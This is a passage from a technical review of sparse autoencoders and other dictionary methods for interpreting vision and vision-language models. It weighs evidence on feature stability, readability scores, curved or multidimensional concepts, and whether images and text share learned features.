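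Fel and colleagues report the effective rank in an appendix, as a share of the block size. In blocks of 16, it is about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs and about 3 for the Group Lasso version. All their measures grow with the block size, but more slowly. The estimate of "two to four" therefore depends on the measure and the variant.

The blog post describes the result as an average over 32,000 concepts. But in the paper's main experiments, dictionaries with that many blocks had at most four directions per block, and only dictionaries with 8,192 blocks or fewer had blocks of 16 directions. Unless the average comes from a separate run, it could not have been higher than four.

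Removing the ReLU may also have influenced the results. Fel and colleagues write that it matters for all their variants. A ReLU would allow only positive coefficients, so a block with two perpendicular directions could reach only a quarter of its plane, and a full circle would not fit. But removing the ReLU can't explain why blocks beat single directions on DINOv3, because the SAE in that comparison also allows negative coefficients. Its effect on the number of dimensions is unknown, since all the BSFs in the study work without a ReLU. SMixAE improved on the artificial data after Fel and colleagues removed its rectifying step, but they changed how it selects blocks at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

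A more basic worry is that a block may contain several concepts. Training rewards only good reconstruction, so if a patch contains 24 one-dimensional concepts and only eight blocks can be active, the best solution may be to put three concepts in each block. These blocks would have three dimensions even if the LRH were true. The BSFs mostly kept the factors apart in the artificial data, but there the researchers could match the number of active blocks to the number of factors. They couldn't do this for DINOv3, because nobody knows the right number.

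One could test this by allowing more active blocks and checking whether the stable rank falls. Another test would be to train BSFs with too few active blocks on artificial activations made only of single directions, and see whether a stable rank of 3 still appears. It would help if someone outside Goodfire ran these tests, because the company developed the method and its blog post about BSFs ends with an advertisement for its own platform. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* already calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", which is fair for the curve detectors but much too strong for the claim that most visual concepts are multidimensional.

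## Are the features found in vision models stable and readable?

If a model stores each concept along its own direction, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should find mostly the same directions, and people should usually be able to say what each one represents. In language models, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can share less than half of their features. Vision models have a similar problem, and the best-known fix may work mainly because it starts every run from the same dictionary. Readability is harder to judge, because the usual scores give conflicting results, and some are almost the same for an untrained autoencoder as for a trained one.

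### Two runs, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the small language model Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, and only the random seed for their starting weights differed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the share was 30%.

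Many of the unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Even across nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. A single SAE therefore misses many features that another would find.

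Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between runs, and longer training increased it. L1 autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

They mention curved concepts as one possible cause, because each run could cover the same curve with different straight directions. A simple circle wouldn't cause much disagreement, though. If eight atoms are evenly spaced around the circle, an atom from a second run is at most 22.5 degrees from the nearest one, which still gives a cosine similarity of 0.92, far above the threshold. Runs could disagree more on concepts that span more dimensions.

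### Keeping the atoms close to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same instability in vision models. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another. The paper measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the feature directions of two runs, after the best one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored 0.54.

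As a first approximation, they interpret this to mean that half of the concepts survive and half are new. The average alone can't show that, because it would also be 0.54 if every atom had a moderately similar partner. In language models, however, Paulo and Belrose found two separate groups of pairs, one with high similarity and one with low.

The archetypal SAE introduced the rule behind the 32,000-feature dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull*: every atom must be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps it inside their convex hull. Averaging over hundreds of millions of tokens would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues used 32,000 cluster centres instead. Their relaxed version also lets each atom move a short distance away from its average:

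D = WC + Λ

C contains the cluster centres, W the weights and Λ the small corrections. The table compares this version with other methods on DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. The last column gives the stable rank, which is low when the atoms point mostly along a few common directions. The two versions of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are older methods that don't use an autoencoder.

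| Method | R² | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 142 |
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 87 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 5.9 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was as stable as the older methods and reconstructed almost as well as the TopK SAE. But its atoms overlapped much more, which supports the suspicion that the constraint caused some of the overlap in the 32,000-feature dictionary.

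The overlap also makes the stability harder to interpret. All three methods with a stability of 0.93 have a stable rank below 7. If most atoms in both runs point in similar directions, they will match fairly well whatever else they represent. Comparing two random sets of averaged activations would show how much of the stability comes from this overlap.

Fel and colleagues have better evidence that the archetypal atoms are useful. They matched each class's weight vector in a classifier to the most similar atom. For a vision transformer and 32,000 atoms, the average similarity was 0.50 with the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.29 with the TopK SAE. In another test, they made collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked how accurately a single feature predicted whether a given object was present. On DINOv2, the accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. Always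 answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, because each collage contains four of 9 to 20 possible objects. The archetypal SAE's lead is therefore substantial, but the test provides little evidence about superposition because the dictionaries had only as many atoms as there were objects.

### Is the stability there before training starts?

*Ablating Archetypes* argues that the stability comes largely from how the runs start. In Fel and colleagues' published code, each atom starts as a particular cluster centre, and the correction starts at zero. Two runs with the same cluster centres therefore start with identical dictionaries and have a stability of 1 before any training.

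*Ablating Archetypes* tests whether the stability comes from the convex-hull constraint or the shared starting point by including a run without the constraint and an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the same cluster centres. The constraint didn't make dictionaries converge faster during training, and the final stability largely reflected the shared start. The source of the stability doesn't matter to someone who only wants feature 512 to mean the same thing after retraining. But stability that comes from a shared start isn't evidence that the features belong to DINOv2, since runs with different starting points might still end up with different features.

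Li tested whether features from different runs have the same effect on a vision model's output. For each setting, he trained five L1 autoencoders from different seeds and paired their features by direction. For each pair, he removed one feature from the model's activations, then separately its partner, and compared the changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

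| Model and layer | Features in the dictionary | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | – |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

Li used the third setting to develop the test, so the result there is less independent than the others. Still, the drop from 70% to 41% when the dictionary doubles agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found in language models. Pairs with similar directions could still fail the test. In layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with high similarity in both directions failed, often because the two features were active on different tokens or with different strengths.

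Few of the failures seem to arise because the second SAE split the same concept into several features. Li tried to imitate each removal with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE, but in layer 6 this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. Too little data may explain more of the failures, since each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images.

### Could random directions do as well?

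An SAE can produce convincing features even when part of it is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines that fix either the directions of the features or their activation patterns at random values. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three kinds of test that are common in work on language models:

| Test | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
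|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines did almost as well, and slightly better at changing the output. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, though this doesn't prove that the trained features are meaningless.

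Li ran a related control on images by training SAEs whose atoms stayed in random directions. In layer 11 of DINOv2, these SAEs still recovered 89% of the variance, although they needed about five times as many active features as the trained ones. None of the 3,200 pairs between a trained feature and a random-direction feature passed the removal test. This is expected, because two features can pass only if they change the activation in almost the same way, and a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost never close to a given atom. The control therefore shows that pairs don't pass by accident, but not that the trained features are readable.

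### How can a language model describe a patch?

Automated interpretability scoring, which Cunningham and colleagues used on language models, tests how well a written description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. An explainer model writes the description, and a simulator, which can be the same model, uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the description predicts the pattern perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help.

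This works because a token is a piece of text that the explainer can read. A patch has no name, so Chiaburu and colleagues had LLaVA turn parts of each image into words:

1. They divided each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares and asked LLaVA to describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
2. They selected the ten images on which the feature was most active. A Gemma language model received the captions and activations for five of them and wrote a one-sentence explanation.
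3. Gemma then received this explanation with captions from the other five images and five random ones, and predicted the activation of all 160 squares on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

Randomly swapping the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions carry useful information. But a good score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Gemma described one DINOv2 feature as responding to green vegetation, and this caption scored 0.76. Yet among the squares Gemma was shown, one of blue sky had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than a field of grass, and two of bird feathers had an activation of 3. The photographs all show birds, so the feature may respond more to whatever surrounds the bird than to vegetation. Captions of separate squares make this kind of feature hard to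 recognise, just as heatmaps can mislead readers about "Elsewhere" features.

### What do 27 configurations show?

Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of SAE (L1, TopK and matching pursuit) on three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer) and three image collections, for a total of 27 configurations. Matching pursuit picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. Every dictionary had 12,288 atoms. The averages in the last column are calculated from their results.

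| Type of SAE | Active features per patch | R² | Coherence | Average readability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | about 6,150 | 93% to 99% | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 90% to 99% | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 89% to 99% | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.35 |

Every configuration reconstructed the activations well, but none had an average readability score above 0.44. Chiaburu and colleagues take this as evidence that a high R² doesn't make an SAE interpretable. They also compared six measures with the readability score and found only three strong pairwise correlations. One of these went against the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), under which sparse codes and nearly perpendicular atoms should occur together. Instead, the dictionaries with the densest codes had the atoms closest to perpendicular.

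These results are weak evidence against the LRH, because most of the codes aren't sparse. The L1 autoencoders kept half of their features active, so they described a vector of 384 or 768 numbers with over 6,000 coefficients. A high R² is easy to reach with that many coefficients. The encoder's batch normalisation probably explains why so many features were active. It centres each feature's input around zero, so a ReLU lets about half of the values through unless training shifts them down, and the L1 penalty was probably too small to do that. Only matching pursuit used a code that was at all sparse, and it had the highest average readability score.

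The link between dense codes and low coherence is also doubtful. Each type of SAE has almost the same number of active features in all nine configurations, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between three designs. The low coherence comes entirely from the L1 autoencoders, and their values are suspiciously constant. Coherence was 0.3146 for all three DINOv2 dictionaries and 0.2111 for the other six, even though those six came from two models and three image collections.

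Trained dictionaries should differ more than that. The numbers are close to those for 12,288 random directions, roughly 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.20 in 768. Training may have left the atoms, or at least the two most similar ones, close to where they started. If so, the L1 results are partly another random baseline, and their low coherence is not evidence of how vision models store concepts.

The measures also disagree for some simpler reasons. Connectivity, the share of feature pairs ever active on the same image, was at its maximum in 23 of the 27 configurations, so it was unlikely to correlate with any other measure. The version of the monosemanticity score that Chiaburu and colleagues used divides by the number of image pairs instead of by their total weight. A feature active on 1% of the images therefore can't score above about 0.0001, even if all of those images show the same thing.

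The evidence that the readability score matches human judgement is thin. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, human and Gemma scores correlated at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features came from matching pursuit and were among the most active, so the test gives little evidence of how the method handles obscure features or the dense SAEs.

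A low score can also come from the captions. LLaVA may leave out the detail that a feature responds to, and a fixed grid can cut an object into unrecognisable pieces. The score also depends on the language model. On the same SAE, the average ranged from 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter one.

The scores aren't low compared with those for text. Chiaburu and colleagues cite an average of about 0.15 for an earlier study of language models, and 19 of their own 27 configurations score higher. But the two studies used different explainers and different features, so the comparison doesn't show whether vision features are more or less readable than language features.

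### Are the measures better for text?

Measures of SAE quality also disagree for language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. When the SAEs being compared were very different, the tests agreed moderately on which were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. When the SAEs were similar, the correlation fell to 0.08. The disagreement among Chiaburu and colleagues' measures therefore doesn't indicate a problem specific to images.

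Two of the tests sometimes gave an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. One measures how well removing features corrects a classifier that relies on a misleading clue, and the other measures whether removing features damages one classifier without damaging related ones. Chanin recommends against using either.

Automated interpretability scoring was more consistent, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five repetitions on the same SAE. But the scores couldn't reliably distinguish four similar SAEs, because the differences between training runs were too large. The most reliable test trained small classifiers on a few SAE features and used 113 datasets instead of the usual five. Even this test distinguished similar SAEs poorly.

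### Checking features against human labels

Another way to test readability is to start from concepts people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using bird photographs labelled with attributes such as colour and pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with objects. For each concept, they looked for features that were active on images with that label and inactive on the others.

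Klotz and colleagues allowed each concept to match as many as three features. They first picked the feature that fitted best, set aside the labelled images it covered, and then looked for a feature that fitted the rest. They counted the concept as present if any of the selected features was active. This works when an SAE has split "striped belly" into separate features for different birds, but not in their own example, where one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, because a striped belly would require both to be active at once. Still, groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

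A match could be a coincidence, for instance if birds with striped bellies usually sit on branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example from a solid breast pattern to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. They checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. If the edits switch on the features for "spotted" in 40% of the bird photographs and switch off those for "solid" in 30%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

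Klotz and colleagues ran two controls on CLIP, one with an untrained SAE and one with random activations. In both, the score for edited images fell almost to zero and the match with human labels also dropped clearly, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. A measure of how well the SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over the whole dictionary, which wasn't its original purpose, but the result suggests that a high average score doesn't show that training has found anything.

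These controls support SAEs more strongly than the random baselines on text do, because they show that training helps a vision SAE find concepts that people recognise. They also show that a stricter test can detect differences that the usual scores miss.

Larger dictionaries weren't always better. Klotz and colleagues tried sizes from 128 to 4,096 features. On the bird photographs, the match with human labels peaked at 512 features for BatchTopK and at 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. With TopK, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edited images got much worse. On the everyday scenes, three of the four types of SAE also responded less well to edits at the largest sizes.

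This fits poorly with the superposition account, in which a dictionary should need many more atoms than the vector has numbers. CLIP's image vectors have at least 768 numbers, so some of the best dictionaries had fewer atoms than that. But the SAEs received only one vector per image, and the bird collection contains fewer than 12,000 images, which isn't much data for 4,096 features. The labels also favour small dictionaries, because a feature for a concept that nobody labelled doesn't raise the score.

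All the SAEs scored well below classifiers trained directly on CLIP's vectors to detect the same attributes. CLIP's vectors therefore contain information about these attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in one to three features. The missing attributes could be spread over more features, or they could be distinctions people make that CLIP doesn't represent as separate concepts.

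## Is the mismatch caused by images, by training or by the tool?

Images are probably not the only cause, because language models also have overlapping atoms, curved concepts, and features that change from one training run to the next. Some of the mismatch comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It is still unclear whether images make it worse, because the vision and language models being compared usually differ in data, training objective and network at once.

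### What should we see in each case?

Pose, lighting and position vary continuously, and every patch of a photograph has some value of each, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. If this difference causes the mismatch, vision models should show it whatever their training objective. A model that handles both kinds of input should also need more active features, or larger blocks, for images than for text.

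But text also describes continuous quantities, so the mismatch can't arise just because images contain them. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl. A more plausible version of this explanation is that continuous properties matter more often in images, since every patch has a brightness while few words involve a quantity like temperature.

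Training could also be responsible. DINOv2's prototypes might pull tokens towards a set of reference points, and encoding position would help with its training on hidden patches. CLIP is trained on captions, which might favour concepts that have names, while language models are trained to predict the next token. If the training objective is the cause, how well an SAE fits should vary among models trained on the same images with different objectives. CLIP, which has no prototypes, should also show weaker signs of archetypes than DINOv2.

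Finally, the SAE may cause the mismatch. It builds every activation from single directions, which may be the wrong units for neural networks in general. In that case, language models should show the same mismatch, and a tool with other units should fit both kinds of model better. Or single directions may be the right units, but the SAE's training fails to find them. A poor fit would then not be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis (LRH).

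These causes can also combine. When an SAE splits InceptionV1's loop of curve orientations into separate detectors, the split depends both on orientation being continuous and on the SAE representing each feature with a single direction.

### What do existing comparisons hold fixed?

The earlier comparison of GPT-2 with CLIP-B/32 changed the data, the training and the type of SAE all at once, so we can't tell from it which one caused the mismatch. The choice of layer can also matter a great deal, as Li's results for DINOv2 show.

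Models that handle both images and text allow better comparisons. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary per model on both image and caption vectors. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of SAE on the same vectors from similar models. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) fed image patches into language models and described the patches with SAEs trained on text. They also compared the vision encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, the last of which learns to predict its own representation of hidden parts of an image.

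The table shows what each comparison keeps the same.

| Comparison | Input | Training | Network | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and CLIP-B/32 | different | different | different | different |
| Twelve vision encoders (Ro and colleagues) | same | different | partly different | same recipe |
| Images and captions (Papadimitriou and colleagues) | different | same | separate encoders | same |
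| Image and text tokens in a language model (Kravets and colleagues) | different | partly shared | extra encoder for images | same, trained on text |
| CLIP, I-JEPA and DINOv2 (Kravets and colleagues) | same | different | two sizes | same |
| Two kinds of SAE (Dhimoïla and colleagues) | same | same | same | different |
| SAEs and regions in language models (*From Directions to Regions*) | same | same | same | different |
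| Single directions and blocks in DINOv3 (Fel and colleagues) | same | same | same | different |

Three of these comparisons change only the dictionary, but none changes only the input or only the training. The evidence about the tool is therefore better controlled than the evidence about images or training.

### Do images and captions share features?

Papadimitriou and colleagues collected 600,000 image and caption vectors from COCO, a set of captioned photographs, for each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For every feature, they calculated a modality score:

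average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on captions)

Scores range from 0, for a feature active only on captions, to 1, for a feature active only on images. Most features scored close to 0 or 1, and those features accounted for nearly all of the total activation.

Images and text may still share concepts, even if most features are active almost only on one or the other. When Papadimitriou and colleagues used each atom's direction to guess whether a vector came from an image or a caption, many atoms did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They attribute the features' sharper split to the SAE's selection step, which keeps only the highest scores. Suppose captions score one standard deviation higher than images on some atom, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Guessing from the score would be right only 69% of the time.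 But if the feature is active only when the score is more than three standard deviations above the captions' average, it is active on about 1 in 740 captions and 1 in 32,000 images, which is an almost complete split.

The separate features are still linked. For a feature i that is active on an image and a feature j that is active on its caption, Papadimitriou and colleagues define a bridge score:

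Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢz′ⱼ] × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the coefficient on the image, z′ⱼ is the coefficient on the caption, and E is the average over matching pairs. The score is high if the two features are often active together and their atoms point in similar directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards is linked to a cluster of caption features.

This is almost the same formula as effective interference, but here the overlap is useful. Ignoring the centring vector, the bridge scores sum to the average inner product between a reconstructed image vector and its reconstructed caption vector. CLIP's training makes matching vectors similar. If no feature were active on both images and captions, and all the atoms were perpendicular, the sum would be zero. So a dictionary with no such shared features must contain overlapping atoms, even if the underlying concepts are perpendicular.

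Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that the unstable features are mostly those that contribute little. Across five runs on SigLIP2 with 4,096 features each, the average stability was only 0.16. For the 512 features with the highest average activation, which supply about 99% of total activation, it was 0.92. If the strongest features mostly pair with each other in both calculations, the rest average about 0.05, which is no better than unrelated directions. Some of these weak features are meaningful, such as one for yaks, but a feature that is rarely active hardly affects the training loss, so training does little to make different runs learn the same one.

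The strongest features also stayed much the same when the training data changed from five images per caption to five captions per image. They are therefore unlikely to be caused by the particular data mix, though this test can't rule out a bias that all these SAEs share.

### Does the split disappear with another SAE?

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for such a bias on six models, including CLIP and SigLIP2. They trained SAEs with 20 active features on a million vectors, with and without an extra term that rewards an image and its caption for using the same features:

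loss = reconstruction error − β × average similarity of the two codes

The extra term's weight, β, was only about 0.0001. The term lowered R² by 2.2 percentage points for the smaller CLIP model and by at most 1.2 for the others. But it increased how much of the similarity between images and captions came from shared features, relative to features specific to one modality. In the smaller CLIP model, the ratio of the two contributions rose from 0.33 to 4.2.

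In the figures Dhimoïla and colleagues report, the ratio rose more than tenfold only for this CLIP model. The other five ratios rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.9, although the paper says the ratio rose more than tenfold across models. For SigLIP2, the final ratio was 1.5, so features for one modality still accounted for about 40% of the similarity by this measure.

The extra term rewards shared features, so finding more of them is weak evidence that the model itself shares them. Dhimoïla and colleagues also tested both SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. When images and captions shared identical atoms, the ordinary SAE's features matched the true ones with a score of 0.29, while the SAE with the extra term scored 0.52. When the two modalities had different atoms, both SAEs scored 0.82, so the extra term didn't seem to invent shared features.

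They also removed all the features for one modality and measured how well the models could still match images with captions. Recall fell by at most 0.021 in five models but by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model. Together, the tests show that two dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors almost equally well and still lead to different conclusions about whether images and text share concepts. The split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found is therefore at least partly caused by the tool.

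Neither study establishes whether images are harder to describe than text. CLIP's training also does little to preserve details that rarely appear in captions, such as the exact angle of a dog's head, so its final vectors are poorly suited to a search for continuous visual properties.

### Can a text dictionary describe image patches?

Kravets and colleagues worked with patch tokens instead of one vector per image. Their system follows the design of LLaVA:

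1. A vision encoder turns an image into 256 patch tokens.
2. A linear projector, the only part that learns, maps these tokens into the input space of a language model.
3. The language model answers questions about the image.
4. SAEs trained only on text describe the image tokens inside the language model.

Normally, the projector learns only from errors in the answers. Kravets and colleagues added the SAEs' squared reconstruction error on the image tokens in the first five layers to the training loss. This pushes the projector to produce tokens that the text-trained SAEs can reconstruct.

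Without this addition, image tokens in two Gemma models activated many features and had high reconstruction errors in the early layers. They came to resemble text only near the end of the network, as *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* had found, and in Llama-3.1-8B they never did. The SAEs were trained without image tokens, so these results may not mean that images are harder to describe. Unfamiliar text can cause the same problem. Typos, for example, raised the number of active features in GPT-2. The difference between Gemma and Llama also shows that the outcome depends on the language model and its SAEs, not only on the images.

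With the addition, image tokens were as sparse and as easy to reconstruct as text from the first layer on. Kravets and colleagues also had another language model check whether any of the three strongest features described something visible in the image. For DINOv2 with the smallest Gemma model, the average success rate tripled.

Accuracy fell only slightly or even rose. With DINOv2, accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about images, fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for the small Gemma model but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama. Sparse sums of text atoms can therefore carry much of the visual information these tasks need, which would be surprising if images were inherently unsuited to such sums.

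However, the projector may achieve this partly by discarding whatever the text dictionary can't represent. It can also reduce the squared error just by shortening the token vectors, since halving a vector's length cuts the error to a quarter if the unexplained share stays the same. But shorter vectors wouldn't explain the better descriptions or the results of steering.

For the steering test, Kravets and colleagues used 100 photographs and tried to remove or replace one object in the language model's description. They subtracted or added a text atom, such as the one for "dog", only on the patches that contained the object. An edit scored 2 if it worked cleanly, 1 if it worked but the model also invented other details, and 0 if it failed. The table shows average scores with the small Gemma model and the best results from SAEs trained on CLIP itself.

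| Encoder | Method | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | text SAE, ordinary projector | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | text SAE, new projector | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | text SAE, ordinary projector | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| I-JEPA | text SAE, new projector | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | text SAE, ordinary projector | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | text SAE, new projector | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | best vision SAE | 1.06 | 0.99 |

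With DINOv2, steering almost always failed without the new projector and often succeeded with it, so the language model does respond to text atoms on image patches. Kravets and colleagues also report improvements of 35% and 47% over the best vision SAEs, but those figures compare DINOv2 with CLIP. When both methods use CLIP as the encoder, the vision SAEs do much better. Because the reported comparison changes both the encoder and the tool, it can't show that text SAEs are better for steering.

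### Does the training objective matter?

The steering results depended heavily on the encoder. To find out why, Kravets and colleagues took strong features whose descriptions named an object in the image and checked whether the most active patch lay on that object. With the small Gemma model, the patch lay on the object in 93% of cases for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. With CLIP, the "cat" feature in one photograph was strongest on a patch that contained no part of the cat.

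Kravets and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. CLIP only has to match a single vector per image to a caption, so nothing forces each patch token to describe its own patch. DINOv2 also learns to predict hidden patches, which rewards local information. I-JEPA predicts hidden regions from their surroundings, and they suggest that this spreads information between neighbouring patches.

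The explanation is plausible, but the encoders also learned from different images, and the I-JEPA model is larger than the other two. CLIP's accuracy also improved with a bigger language model, though it stayed well below DINOv2's. The outlier tokens that store information about the whole image could produce errors like CLIP's, but they probably don't explain the whole gap, because this version of DINOv2 had no registers either.

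This test measures where a feature is active, not whether the concept is a direction, a region or a curve. Ro and colleagues' comparison of reconstruction quality bears more directly on that question, but the differences between models don't neatly match their training objectives. SigLIP2 reached a higher R² than CLIP-B/16, although both were trained on images paired with text.

Curved representations also appear in models trained with other objectives, which counts against explaining the mismatch by one particular objective. InceptionV1 learned to classify labelled photographs and has no prototypes or attention, yet it represents the orientation of curves as a loop. Llama learned from text and has curved representations of colours and temperatures. DINOv2's prototypes can't have caused either model's representations. They might still cause the archetypes that the Minkowski representation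 hypothesis (MRH) describes, and repeating the archetype tests on CLIP would help test this.

### Do other tools also work better on text?

The theoretical argument for the MRH is based on attention heads, which language models also have, and not on images. If the argument explains why SAEs fit DINOv2 imperfectly, we should expect a similar misfit in Llama and Gemma.

Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs fragment curved concepts in Llama. They argue that this could explain the instability of features and several other known failures of SAEs. Steering along one atom could push an activation off the curve, and a single fragment could be hard to describe. These failures also occur in vision models, so the cause may be the same in both. But the results from SigLIP2 suggest a simpler explanation for much of the instability, that rarely used features have little effect on the loss.

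*From Directions to Regions* tested an alternative to single directions on language models. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), divides the activation space into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions and describes an activation as

a ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of the best-fitting region, W contains ten directions in which that region varies, and z gives the position along them. Some regions cover a broad theme such as film genres, and others cover one word in different contexts. Neighbouring regions often belong together. The regions for happiness and surprise, for instance, are part of a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

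The method steers a model by moving an activation towards a centre:

a′ = (1 − α)a + αμ

Steering stops at α = 1, when the activation reaches the centre, much as it should for archetypes under the MRH. For Gemma-2-2B, this roughly doubled the median steering score compared with SAE features. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the median by about a third, although one of the two layers was an exception. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

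The regions also seemed far easier to interpret, though the test differed between the two methods. Judges could make sense of 96% of an activation's parts with MFA and 29% with SAEs, weighting each part by its length. MFA produces only two parts, the centre and the position around it, and the judges assessed the position by looking at similar examples. An SAE produces many parts, and each one's existing description had to fit the context on its own.

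In another test, the researchers looked for the part of an activation that a model uses to represent a particular fact. When the fact was a city's continent, MFA scored 85.7 in Gemma and SAEs scored 71.7, but the researchers had trained the MFA on the benchmark's own training examples, which may account for some of its lead. On multiple-choice questions, even principal component analysis (PCA) beat SAEs in both models, and it also beat MFA in Llama.

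These results support the view that single directions are often an inconvenient unit for language models too. They don't show that activations consist of regions, since a method can help steer a model without matching how the model stores concepts.

A more direct comparison would measure how many dimensions concepts have in text and in images. MFA can't provide that number because the researchers fixed it at ten in advance. Fel and colleagues estimated two to four dimensions, but only for DINOv3. If the block-sparse featurizer they used gave a similar figure for Llama, their spatial explanation would be much less convincing.

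Separating the effect of the data from the effect of training would be harder. One could train two transformers with the same architecture, one to predict hidden words in text and the other to predict hidden patches in photographs, then fit SAEs and block-sparse featurizers of the same size to both. But the two tasks would still differ, because only words come from a fixed vocabulary. Giving the patches a fixed vocabulary would make the tasks match but would also remove much of the continuous variation that the experiment is meant to test.

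## Which interpretability method suits which model?

The best interpretability method usually depends more on the question than on the model, so a researcher can choose one without first settling why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit vision models imperfectly. For the same DINOv2 activations, a probe is better for testing whether they contain an object's orientation, and an SAE is better when nobody knows yet what a classifier relies on. But every method can find only concepts stored in certain ways, and some of the failures are predictable.

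### What can an encoder isolate?

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, trace many of these failures to the SAE's encoder. The encoder first computes a list of scores v, one per feature. It then replaces v with the nearest list in a set S of permitted codes:

z = the member π of S with the smallest ‖π − v‖²

This step is a projection onto the constraint set S. The table shows what three types of SAE do with scores of 3, 1 and −2.

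| Type | Permitted codes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no negative numbers | 3, 1, 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | no negative numbers, at most one above zero | 3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 | every number is zero or above 1.5 | 3, 0, 0 |

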